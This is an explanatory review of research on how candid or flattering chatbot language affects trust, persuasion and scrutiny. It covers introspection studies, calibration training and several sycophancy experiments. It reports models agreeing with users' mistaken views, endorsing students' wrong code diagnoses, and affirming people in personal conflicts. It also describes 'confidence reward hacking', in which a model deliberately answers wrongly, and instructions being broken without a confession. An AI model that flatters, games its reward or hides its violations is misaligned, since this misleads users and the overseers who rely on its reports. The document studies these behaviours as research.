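# Perceived authenticity in language models: its effects on trust, persuasion and scrutiny, and the safeguards proposed

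## What perceived authenticity is and how studies measure it

In research on chatbots, perceived authenticity is a user's judgement that a language model's words are sincere. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce new text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Chatbots sometimes write about themselves. For example, a chatbot might tell someone writing a leaflet that the local museum opened in 1931 and, when asked whether that is certain, reply, "Honestly, no. I'm bad with dates like this, and I'd hate for you to print it unchecked."

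The reply has a candid style, meaning wording that signals frankness, such as bluntness, an admitted mistake or expressed doubt. Its last clause moves toward a vulnerable style, in which a model's output presents feelings, weakness or hardship as the model's own. The writer could easily conclude that the chatbot was being honest, but that conclusion combines several separate questions.

### True, grounded or sincere-sounding

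The model's claim to be bad with dates can be checked by asking it for the opening dates of two hundred museums and counting the errors. Whether the claim reflects anything in the model is a separate question. The model may have made the claim because of some internal signal that the date was uncertain, or because people who are asked "are you sure?" often write something similar. In the second case, the claim could still be true by luck. Whether the reply seems sincere is a third question, which concerns the reader's impression.

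Whether a model's statement sounds sincere is separate from whether it is accurate. If a company instructs its chatbot to apologise for its dates before every answer, the apology may sound heartfelt and be accurate in general, but it doesn't help a user judge whether a particular date is right. A bare "confidence: 0.4" may follow the model's error rate closely without seeming sincere to anyone. Geld (2024), in *Faking It Right*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, uses the term "pragmatic authenticity" for the user's experience of an interaction as genuine. "Ontological authenticity" would require the AI to have the emotions or intelligence it displays. Perceived authenticity is the pragmatic kind, and a high score is not evidence that the model's statements are true.

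Researchers use the term introspection when they study whether a model's self-descriptions reflect anything inside it, and they require more than introspective-sounding language. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites a definition by Comsa and Shanahan that requires a causal connection between the inner state and the report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies four criteria from Lindsey. The report must describe the state correctly, and the state must cause the report. The causal path must stay inside the model, so inferring a fault from oddities in its own earlier output does not qualify. Finally, the report must arise from a representation of the state, rather than from a direct translation of the state into words.

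The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence is mixed by standards like these. It describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model did this more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, so it apparently used information that the second model lacked. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

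*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that even the positive results have been overinterpreted, because models that appeared to detect tampering with their internal states may have detected only that something was unusual. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), by contrast, compares a version of a model whose self-descriptions match its behaviour with one whose self-descriptions do not, and finds several signs that accurate self-report shares an internal cause with the knowledge it describes. Grounded self-description therefore seems possible, but the leaflet writer still cannot tell from the wording of this reply whether it is grounded.

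### Where the frank tone comes from

Models learn first from human writing, in which people often admit things, and this writing influences models' responses. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that models tend to use an expression of doubt or certainty more often when it is more common in text collections.

Developers then train the model on judgements of its answers, which makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) notes that the score has to combine many things, including correctness, safety and what users tend to prefer, and that too strong a preference signal can make a model overly agreeable. This is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating users beyond what the facts or good judgement support. In one form of it, stance adaptation, a model shifts its stated opinion towards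 the user's. Warmth, the impression of friendliness and good intent that wording gives, is different from both, because a warm reply can still flatly contradict the user.

According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), modern training also pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits, which helps to explain why they write that they are happy to help or sorry for a mistake. In the paper of the same title, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's emotional words therefore have some connection to what happens inside it, although representing the concept of regret does not amount to feeling regret.

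A single written instruction can produce a confiding manner too. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025), researchers wanted one model to win another's trust. One of their instructions was to connect through "reciprocal self-disclosure", and it included a sample line about feeling "kind of overwhelmed lately", although the model had no recent experience for the line to describe.

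### What an admission costs

A person's admission of weakness is evidence of sincerity because the speaker loses something by making it. According to signalling theory, as *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) summarises it, a signal is more credible the more it takes from the sender in time, effort, emotion or reputation. A signal appears to take more when it is hard to fake, when others can verify it, and when sending it involves some sacrifice. For example, a handwritten apology meets all three conditions better than a text message does.

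*Research*, an article from the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes a study in which leaders wrote how they would introduce themselves to prospective workers. Hardly any mentioned a weakness, probably because they feared for their image. This reluctance makes the exceptions more effective. Kouchaki, one of the researchers, explains in Kellogg Insight's *The Case for Admitting (Some) Flaws at Work* that a leader who reveals more than people expect seems less strategic, and so more authentic. The flaws are relatable ones such as poor time management, not failures of morality or competence. The benefit appeared when leaders volunteered the weakness, but not when someone required them to reveal it.

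Unlike the leader, a chatbot has no job or standing among colleagues to lose by admitting a weakness, and it can print "I'm bad with dates" as easily as "I'm excellent with dates". The user usually can't verify the statement on the spot. Nor is the admission voluntary in a revealing sense, since training or an instruction may have made it the default. Economists call such messages cheap talk, which *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) defines as communication that is "costless and not directly verifiable". If the leader's admission was evidence because it risked something, the chatbot's admission is not evidence on that basis.

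Evidence from a labour market shows that a written signal can stop being informative once it takes little effort to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, employers valued applications that workers had tailored to the job. An application one standard deviation more tailored than another raised the chance of hiring as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids in the sample ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market without this signal, in which workers in the top fifth of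 ability were hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The study concerned human applicants using a writing tool, so it applies to a model's remarks about itself only by analogy, but the mechanism is the same.

Unlike those employers, readers do not always adjust for AI use. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from written messages, even though AI is widely used. But participants in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) judged messages less warm if a label said that AI had helped to write them. The paper's explanation is that readers normally take the effort of putting a feeling into words as a sign that the feeling is sincere.

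### The reply: training can supply the cost

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that cheap talk, meaning statements that are as easy to make when false as when true, can inform when the two sides' interests are close enough or when the speaker has a reliable record. Theorists also allow for "babbling", in which messages carry no information. A model can have a reliable record, but its developers can do better by penalizing misstatements during training, so that its admissions follow its real error rate.

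Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out what such a scheme needs. The model answers a question and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. In a scheme that Damani and colleagues proposed, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². If the model's true chance of being right is p, its expected reward is

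p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c².

If an answer has a probability p = 0.7 of being correct, stating a confidence of 0.7 earns an expected reward of 0.49. Overstating confidence at 0.95 earns about 0.43, and understating it at 0.5 earns 0.45. For any p, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, where the reward is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also earns more by answering as well as it can.

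If the scheme drops the 1 for being correct and rewards only well-matched confidence, the honest 70% answer earns −0.21 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero earns almost 0, so the model does best by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and found that it can arise on practical datasets.

OpenAI applied a related idea to admissions of misconduct by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate "confession" after its main answer, reporting whether it had followed its instructions. Training scored the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the main answer's score. In tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That average includes cases where the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations it failed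 to confess must be higher. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept that used limited computation and data.

The reply refutes the claim that a model's admissions can never be evidence, but it helps the leaflet writer less. A trained admission is credible because of the training behind it and the tests done afterwards, and the sentence itself shows neither. Two models could make the same admission about dates, one because it gets 60% of them wrong and the other because its raters preferred frank replies. Stated confidence also depends on training to be credible. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found it nearly unrelated to models' internal signal of accuracy, whereas *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training most errors came with low confidence.

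### Why tone works on readers

A chatbot's words take little effort to produce, but people respond to them partly because they apply to computers the social rules they apply to each other. Researchers call this the "computers are social actors" paradigm. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, cite evidence that compliments from a computer can please people about as much as compliments from a person. On this account, the leaflet writer treats the chatbot's admission like a colleague's and assumes the chatbot risked as much by making it. But Sun and Wang add that flattery may be easier to notice in a text chat, because readers have no face or voice to go on and rely more on wording, and because a chatbot can change its tone or opinion faster than a person would.

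People also have limited attention, so they often judge a message by surface cues instead of working through it carefully. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) counts fluent and coherent language among the main cues. It also points to the halo effect, in which one good trait leads people to assume others. Frankness could have this effect if people assume that a chatbot that is honest about dates is careful about everything else. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* raises a similar concern that a cooperative, unconfrontational tone may make people less wary.

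Both ideas suggest that more warmth and candour should bring more trust, but a theory from research on advertising and sales suggests a limit. In this theory, people know something about how others try to influence them, and once they notice an attempt, they reinterpret the whole exchange. Sun and Wang describe social cues as adding up towards a threshold, beyond which behaviour begins to look strategic. A single friendly cue may pass as genuine, but friendliness combined with praise and sudden agreement looks like a sales pitch. The theory does not specify where the threshold lies, so many different results can be made to fit it after the fact.

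### Trust, reliance, persuasion and scrutiny

Gulati and Oliver give the common definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects good intentions or behaviour from the other party. For chatbots, it is useful to distinguish cognitive trust, the belief that a source is competent and reliable, from affective trust, the feeling of being cared for by it. Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, developed a questionnaire to measure the two separately. Reliance is acting on a model's advice, whether or not one reports trusting it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) also distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and both from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. Persuasion is a change in a person's attitude or belief caused by a message. Scrutiny is the effort a user makes to question or check what a model says.

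Trust, reliance, liking and checking don't always go together. A clerk with a deadline in ten minutes may rely on a tool she distrusts. Someone may be fond of a companion chatbot but never ask it about tax. The leaflet writer may trust the museum date and still look it up because two thousand copies are about to be printed.

Experiments also show that a chatbot's behavior can affect one of these measures without significantly affecting another. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), a model's show of emotional empathy affected how close people felt to it but not, significantly, how much they trusted it, while its competence affected both. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight chatbot personalities and found a medium-sized effect on rated competence but no significant difference in rated trust (p = .06, just above the usual threshold). Sun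 and Wang found that the chatbot's manner affected rated trust, but participants' attitudes to self-driving cars, the topic of the conversation, did not change significantly overall. Survey averages also differed in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of when people check a chatbot's answers. Participants rated the warmth of the answers at 5.22 out of 7, but their trust in AI chatbots at only 3.43. Because measuring one of these things does not measure the rest, designs like that of *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), which recorded both what 100 participants did and how much trust they reported, are more informative than a rating scale alone.

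### The acceptance gap

Even a record of what people did can mislead, because more reliance is good when the advice is right and bad when it is wrong. The acceptance gap separates the two cases:

acceptance gap = P(accept | correct) − P(accept | wrong)

In words, it is the share of correct answers a user accepts minus the share of wrong answers the user accepts. For example, an assistant might give 100 answers, 80 of them correct, in a plain style and then give the same answers in a candid style.

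| | Plain style | Candid style |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All answers accepted | 76 | 92 |
| Acceptance gap | 45 points | 15 points |

With the candid style, the user accepts nearly every answer, so the gap shrinks by two thirds. It would be zero if the user accepted every answer or rejected every answer. A study that counted only acceptance would report the candid style as a success.

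The gap also doesn't distinguish between rejecting good answers and accepting bad ones. In this example, the user makes 20 mistakes under each style. With the plain wording, they reject 12 good answers and accept 8 bad ones; with the candid wording, they reject 4 good answers and accept 16 bad ones. Which is worse depends on the task. Rejecting good answers may be the greater nuisance for restaurant tips, but accepting bad ones is clearly worse for drug doses.

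### What the questionnaires capture

Studies nearly always measure perceived authenticity with a short questionnaire. Sun and Wang use three items on whether the chatbot seemed artificial, insincere or trying to please. Geld had 23 people talk to ChatGPT by voice and then rate it on five scales: truthful to deceptive, consistent to unreliable, coherent to confused, authentic to inauthentic, and authorized to unauthorized.

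People's answers to those five pairs were not very consistent. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when people answer a scale's items consistently, was only .376. Dropping "authorized" raised it to .614, which is still modest. A survey of 542 people in China, *Understanding User Acceptance of AI-Driven Chatbots in China's E-Commerce* (2025), used a three-item measure of authenticity and found a similar alpha of .615. Its scales for risk, usefulness and intention to use all scored above .8. People seem to have a clearer idea of what "useful" means for a chatbot than of what "authentic" means.

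The wording of the items is also a problem. "Truthful" and "consistent" are judgements of accuracy and reliability, so a participant who merely finds the chatbot correct will raise its authenticity score. Geld's scores also had a correlation of .698 with how likeable people found the chatbot, so it is unclear whether the scale measured much beyond general liking. Scales for people have a clearer basis. Luebke and Engelmann, in *Perceiving politicians as true to themselves*, developed and validated one for politicians, who have a past and a private life that their words can match or contradict. It is hard to say what a chatbot would be true to, so the items measure the impression it makes instead.

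Authenticity scores correlate with other outcomes that companies care about. In the Chinese survey, they accounted for 19% of the variation in people's intention to use chatbots, and *Designing Authentic Customer-Chatbot Interactions* (2025) links them to trust, rapport and satisfaction. However, the Chinese figures come from a single survey, so people who already like using chatbots may rate them as more authentic. This kind of questionnaire also cannot measure whether the chatbot was right, whether its remarks about itself had any basis in the model, or whether the person went on to check. Researchers have to measure these separately, by deciding in advance which answers are wrong and recording what people do with them.

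## Agreement in a flattering or a neutral tone

According to the theory about sales tactics, friendliness and agreement should each pass as genuine more easily alone than together. Sun and Wang tested that combination in an experiment presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, and asked people directly how sincere the chatbot had seemed. Agreement made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and a neutral one more authentic. The second finding is more troubling because it suggests that a chatbot could gain undeserved trust by agreeing with people in a neutral tone.

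### Four versions of one chatbot

The participants were 224 US adults from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each had a short written conversation about autonomous vehicles with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Sun and Wang chose the topic because opinion was almost evenly divided in a pretest, with 45% of people in favour, 40% against and 15% neutral.

The four versions of the chatbot used the same background material but had different hidden instructions. Two began with a balanced view, then moved towards the user's opinion and supported it, "even if they express biased or uninformed opinions". The other two kept presenting pros and cons whatever the user wrote. In each pair, one version had a complimentary tone, with enthusiasm and phrases such as "I'm so glad you brought that up". The other had a neutral tone, and its instructions ruled out thanks, apologies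 and hedging.

In the paper's sample conversations, agreement sounds different depending on the tone. When a user who distrusts self-driving cars says that humans should stay in control, the complimentary, adapting version calls this "such a brilliant perspective". When an enthusiast says that the cars will make roads safer, the neutral, adapting version replies, "Available data supports your observation." The second reply agrees just as readily, but it reads like a report of evidence.

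After the chat, participants rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

- "The chatbot's responses felt artificial to me."
- "The chatbot's messages seemed insincere."
- "The chatbot is pretending something just to please its users."

Sun and Wang reversed the scores, so that a higher number means more perceived authenticity.

### The effect of agreement depends on tone

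| Tone | Adapting | Balanced | Adapting minus balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 | −0.48 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 | +0.38 |

Averaged over both tones, agreement made almost no difference to authenticity (p = .81), because the loss in one row cancels the gain in the other. But the effect of agreement depended on tone, which statisticians call an interaction. The difference between the two rows was −0.48 − 0.38 = −0.86 points, and it was significant, F(1,217) = 4.58, p = .033.

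The evidence for each row alone is weaker. The reported standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each mean, are about 0.2, so the differences of −0.48 and +0.38 have standard errors of about 0.28 and 0.29. Neither difference is twice its standard error, the rough test for significance. The data therefore support the claim that tone changes the effect of agreement better than the claim that agreement makes a neutral chatbot seem more authentic. The warning about quiet agreement depends on the second claim.

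The interaction is also small. Its partial eta squared is .02, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation in authenticity scores that the other factors leave unexplained. Sun and Wang planned their sample to detect a medium-sized interaction. A new study would need roughly 380 people to have an 80% chance of detecting one this small. Even the highest score, 4.09, is close to the middle of the scale, so participants on average neither accepted nor rejected the idea that the chatbot was insincere.

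It is unclear how much friendlier the complimentary tone seemed than the neutral one. The preprint reports that participants found it significantly friendlier (p = .003) but prints the same mean, 4.81, for both tones, so at least one of those means must be a misprint. In a pretest with 98 people, the complimentary tone scored 5.22 and the neutral one 4.52. The preprint also gives an average authenticity score of 4.25 for all participants, which is higher than any of the four group means. The overall average and the group means may have been calculated at different stages of scoring, one before the scores were reversed and the other after, but the preprint doesn't explain the mismatch.

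Participants' comments support the result for the complimentary, adapting version. A 24-year-old man called it "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a yes-man. A 34-year-old woman complained that it agreed with everything but added little information for or against her arguments. People who had talked to the complimentary but balanced version commented more favorably. A 69-year-old man liked how it "pleasantly countered" his statements.

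### Reactance and social presence

Sun and Wang thought a chatbot's manner might affect trust by three routes, including authenticity and psychological reactance. Reactance is the anger and fault-finding people show when they feel someone is trying to control what they think. A chatbot that shifts towards the user's view gives little cause for it. Reactance averaged 2.09 with the adapting versions and 2.75 with the balanced ones (p = .004).

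The third route was social presence, the sense of being in contact with someone. It was higher on average with the complimentary versions (4.10) than with the neutral ones (3.56, p = .01). This fits the idea that people apply social rules to computers, since a warm reply gives them more social cues to respond to.

Sun and Wang then used mediation analysis to estimate how much adaptation raised trust through each route. Adaptation added an estimated 0.25 points to cognitive trust, on a seven-point scale, by lowering reactance. The figures show no effect on affective trust through reactance, although the paper describes one. The printed estimate is −0.01, with a 95% interval that includes zero (−0.07 to 0.04). Adaptation added more to affective trust (0.27 points) than to cognitive trust (0.16) through social presence, as one would expect of a feeling of company.

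These estimates assume that lower reactance raised trust. The experiment can show that adaptation lowered reactance, because it assigned participants to chatbots at random. It can't test the effect of reactance on trust in the same way, because participants rated both after the same chat. Someone who enjoyed the conversation might report little irritation and a lot of trust without either causing the other.

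The complimentary, adapting version also had opposing effects on cognitive trust. The combination of compliments and adaptation lowered it by an estimated 0.16 points through authenticity, while adaptation raised it by an estimated 0.25 points through reactance. These estimates come from separate models, so one can't strictly add them. The preprint also doesn't compare the four groups' trust ratings directly, so it is unclear whether the "yes man" lost any trust overall.

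Participants' average opinion of autonomous vehicles did not change significantly, whichever version of the chatbot they had talked to. The average could hide individual changes, however, because an adapting chatbot encourages supporters to be more favourable and opponents to be less so, and in an evenly divided group these shifts would cancel out. The individual results are more reassuring, because most people's opinions stayed the same or moved by a single point, and people with extreme views moved least. A chat of a few minutes may also be too short to change anyone's mind.

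### Does quiet agreement lead to over-trust?

In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says a chatbot may seem more authentic when it adapts its opinions in a neutral tone, which makes its influence "much harder to detect". For users to trust the chatbot more than its answers deserve, they would first have to misjudge the agreement.

Participants partly noticed the adaptation. Asked whether the chatbot's position had shifted towards theirs, they rated the adapting versions 4.58 and the balanced ones 4.01. The preprint reports these scores for both tones together, so they can't show whether a neutral tone hid the shift. Some people noticed it and approved. One man thought it "totally fine for an AI to adjust" to a user with valid arguments. Another saw that the chatbot was agreeing with him and concluded that he was making good points. Both took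 the agreement as a response to their reasoning, when the chatbot had been instructed to agree.

We cannot tell from this experiment whether participants trusted the chatbot too much, because opinions about autonomous vehicles cannot be scored as right or wrong, and Sun and Wang did not record whether anyone checked a claim. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Invisible Saboteurs*, which used a task with right and wrong answers. They asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used two chatbots, one that endorsed the student's wrong diagnoses and one that corrected them. The researchers kept the chatbots similar in sentiment, so they differed mainly in agreement, not flattery.

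Students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and performed significantly worse with the agreeing chatbot. Unhelpful over-reliance, in which a student followed irrelevant or incorrect advice, made up 47.4% of interactions with it, compared with 3% for the correcting one. Yet the students rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. Because the researchers designed the agreeing chatbot to support mistakes, some of the harm was expected, and the students' failure to reflect it in their ratings is the more informative result. The sample was small and Bo and colleagues did not measure authenticity, but their result supports the worry about quiet agreement more strongly than Sun and Wang's own data do.

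A much larger experiment gives a reason not to generalise from it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people ten decisions each, from a set of thirty that included investing, forecasting and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. If people take a chatbot's agreement at face value, talking to it should push those leaning in opposite directions further apart.

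An ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. People also made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the gap would widen. Instructing the chatbot to be more supportive raised the share of supporting considerations to 77% and almost eliminated the narrowing, but the gap still did not widen.

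Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people used to chatbots expect them to side with the user, and so discount what they say. Participants who used AI less than weekly benefited less, which fits this account. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. This comparison is correlational, but it supports Sun and Wang's suspicion that the content of agreement matters more than the compliments around it.

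The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In the decision study, more than a third of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised still supported the other side, so users learned something from it. In the programming study, the agreeing chatbot endorsed the errors that students needed to find. On this evidence, agreement in a neutral tone is most harmful when users need correction and get agreement instead. Conlon and Schwardmann also warn that such agreement may have stronger effects on matters tied to people's identity, which their tasks mostly avoided.

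Trust ratings in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) are harder to reconcile with Sun and Wang's result. In the study, 200 people discussed three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The most sycophantic version was trusted no less than the model without special instructions, though it should have lost trust if adding agreement to validation arouses suspicion. Trust fell instead for the version told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, which scored 3.73 out of 5, against 4.26 for the model without special instructions.

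In a separate test without participants, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the unmodified one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Trust therefore did not rise with reliability, but Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed agreement and tone together, so either could explain the ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which studied advice about personal conflicts, also found that agreement raised trust.

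### Open flattery on factual questions

An older experiment found the opposite. For *Flattering to Deceive*, María Victoria Carro had 100 people answer three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants guessed, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer, though consulting the chatbot was optional for the last two questions. Half had standard ChatGPT, and half had a version instructed to praise users and never contradict them.

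With standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 with the flattering version. Because the flattering version always agreed, it could only recommend the answer the user already had. Its figure therefore mostly shows how many people thought it worth consulting.

The task helps explain why. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a guess wants to know whether the guess is right, and agreement is useful only if the chatbot would have disagreed with a wrong one. Suppose a user's guess has a 40% chance of being right. If a chatbot confirms 90% of right guesses and 10% of wrong ones, its "yes" raises that chance to about 86%. If it confirms every guess, its "yes" leaves the chance at 40%. Constant agreement is harder to recognise as uninformative in a conversation about opinions, because the user can always suppose that a good argument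 persuaded the chatbot.

Carro also told half of each group the correct answers, to see whether people disliked the flattery or the errors it led to. Reported trust in the flattering version fell significantly only among those who saw the answers (p = .0016, against p = .26 for the rest), which suggests that people disliked the errors. But the participants' comments suggest that they disliked the flattery itself. Sixteen people who never saw the answers relied on the flattering chatbot throughout, yet fifteen of them described it as unreliable or inaccurate, twelve because it kept agreeing with them.

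There are two reasons to be careful with the comparison. Carro excluded 70 of the original 170 participants, some of them because the flattering chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers, so the remaining group saw it at its most extreme. The instructions also exaggerated both praise and agreement, so it is unclear which of them people disliked. The study is evidence about blatant flattery from a 2024 chatbot. Many participants attributed the behaviour to the customised version and said they would happily go back to the ordinary one.

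### Sun and Wang's recommendations

Sun and Wang recommend that a chatbot tell users when it is adapting to their opinions. They also want friendly chatbots to hold consistent positions, present conflicting perspectives and ask questions such as "Can you identify any potential counterarguments?" In their view, users should be able to adjust how friendly and how adaptive a chatbot is, and organisations should teach people to recognise AI persuasion. They point developers to existing methods of reducing sycophancy, such as further training on specially written examples and combining several people's judgements when training a model.

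The experiment tested none of these measures, but its friendly, balanced chatbot did well, which suggests that a developer can combine a pleasant manner with a steady position. A notice that the chatbot adapts is less certain to help. It might alert someone who had missed the shift, but the man who thought he was making good points already knew that the chatbot agreed with him. He needed to know that it would also have agreed with the opposite view. A control for adaptiveness could even make the problem worse, because people who like agreement could ask for more of it.

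Sun and Wang also advise designers of friendly chatbots to put authenticity before agreement. But the authenticity score is a flawed target to optimise, because a developer could raise it by removing the compliments and leaving the agreement in place. In their table, the neutral chatbot that gave way scored 4.09, while the friendly one that kept its position scored 4.03.

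## Flattering advice about personal conflicts

Advice about a personal conflict, such as whether it was fair to leave a sister off a guest list, cannot be checked the way the month of Napoleon's death or a repaired program can. People still ask chatbots for it, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. Conlon and Schwardmann warned that agreement may have stronger effects where people's identity is involved, as it is in a quarrel with a partner or a parent.

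In a paper published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues studied "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms users' actions, views and self-image. For example, a user might write, "I think I did something wrong," and the model might answer, "You did what's right for you." The answer is probably what the user hoped to hear, but a test that counted agreement with explicit claims would miss it because it contradicts what the user said.

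### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with people, using three datasets. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, date from 2025 or earlier.

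The headline result, that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, is a difference in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports it as "49 percent more likely". On the advice questions, human answers affirmed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from 39%. These differences average 48 percentage points and range from 38 to 55, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The models' average was therefore about 87%, more than double the human rate. A 49% increase on 39% would have been only 58%, lower than any of the 11 models scored.

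The source of the figure 49 is less clear. A caption in the published version gives it for the advice questions, but the text gives 48 for them. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) applies it to the advice questions and the Reddit posts together. For the Reddit posts, the difference can only be expressed in percentage points, because the human rate was zero.

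That zero follows from how the posts were selected, since Cheng and colleagues took only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average, ranging from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. A second group of people would presumably also have disagreed with the forum sometimes, so not all of the 51% can be counted as flattery.

The researchers also excluded answers that stayed neutral or helped without taking a side, so a typical model's rate on the advice questions is based on 885 of its 3,027 answers. In a check in the 2025 preprint that counts every answer, two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, explicitly endorsed users less often than people did, while the other nine still did so more often.

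Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human side of the comparison in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng argued that highly rated comments and expert answers may not capture ordinary social life, where "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis Says, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). A friend who hears about a conflict will probably be kinder than a stranger voting on Reddit.

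In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues replied that the right baseline depends on the role people give an AI, and that people give it several, including adviser, editor and source of a neutral outside opinion. They had chosen judges with no stake in the dispute because many users see AI as neutral. Judgements from paid online workers led to similar results. Cheng and colleagues left open whether people close to the user would have sided with the user more or less than these judges did. Meng's point affects how excessive the models' agreement looks, but not the experiments in the original paper, because those compared two kinds of answer with each other.

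### Approval against disapproval

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. Forum users had blamed the poster in all four, but GPT-4o's answers had not. Participants read an answer that either took their side or said they were in the wrong.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. To take part, they had to remember a conflict very similar to one of four kinds, such as excluding someone or upsetting a partner by meeting an ex. The researchers turned away more than half of the 1,713 people recruited because they could not remember one.

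The live chatbot was GPT-4o with a hidden instruction to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". When the researchers gave the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, those models endorsed users at rates similar to the approving version's.

The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

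| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
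| Wish to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. Willingness to repair combines three statements, about apologising, doing something to make things better and changing oneself. Performance trust is belief in the AI's capability, much like cognitive trust. Moral trust is belief in the AI's integrity, and people reported more of it when the AI approved of them. Two of the six items that measure it are "is truthful" and "is genuine", so it overlaps with perceived authenticity.

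Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. After a disapproving answer, 75% of the messages apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. Writing a message is closer to actual behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody would receive these messages.

The preprint contained only the first and third experiments, with 1,604 people. Its results for those two are almost the same as in the published version, with a headline figure of 50% instead of 49%. The published version added the experiment on the stated source, which brought the total to 2,405 people.

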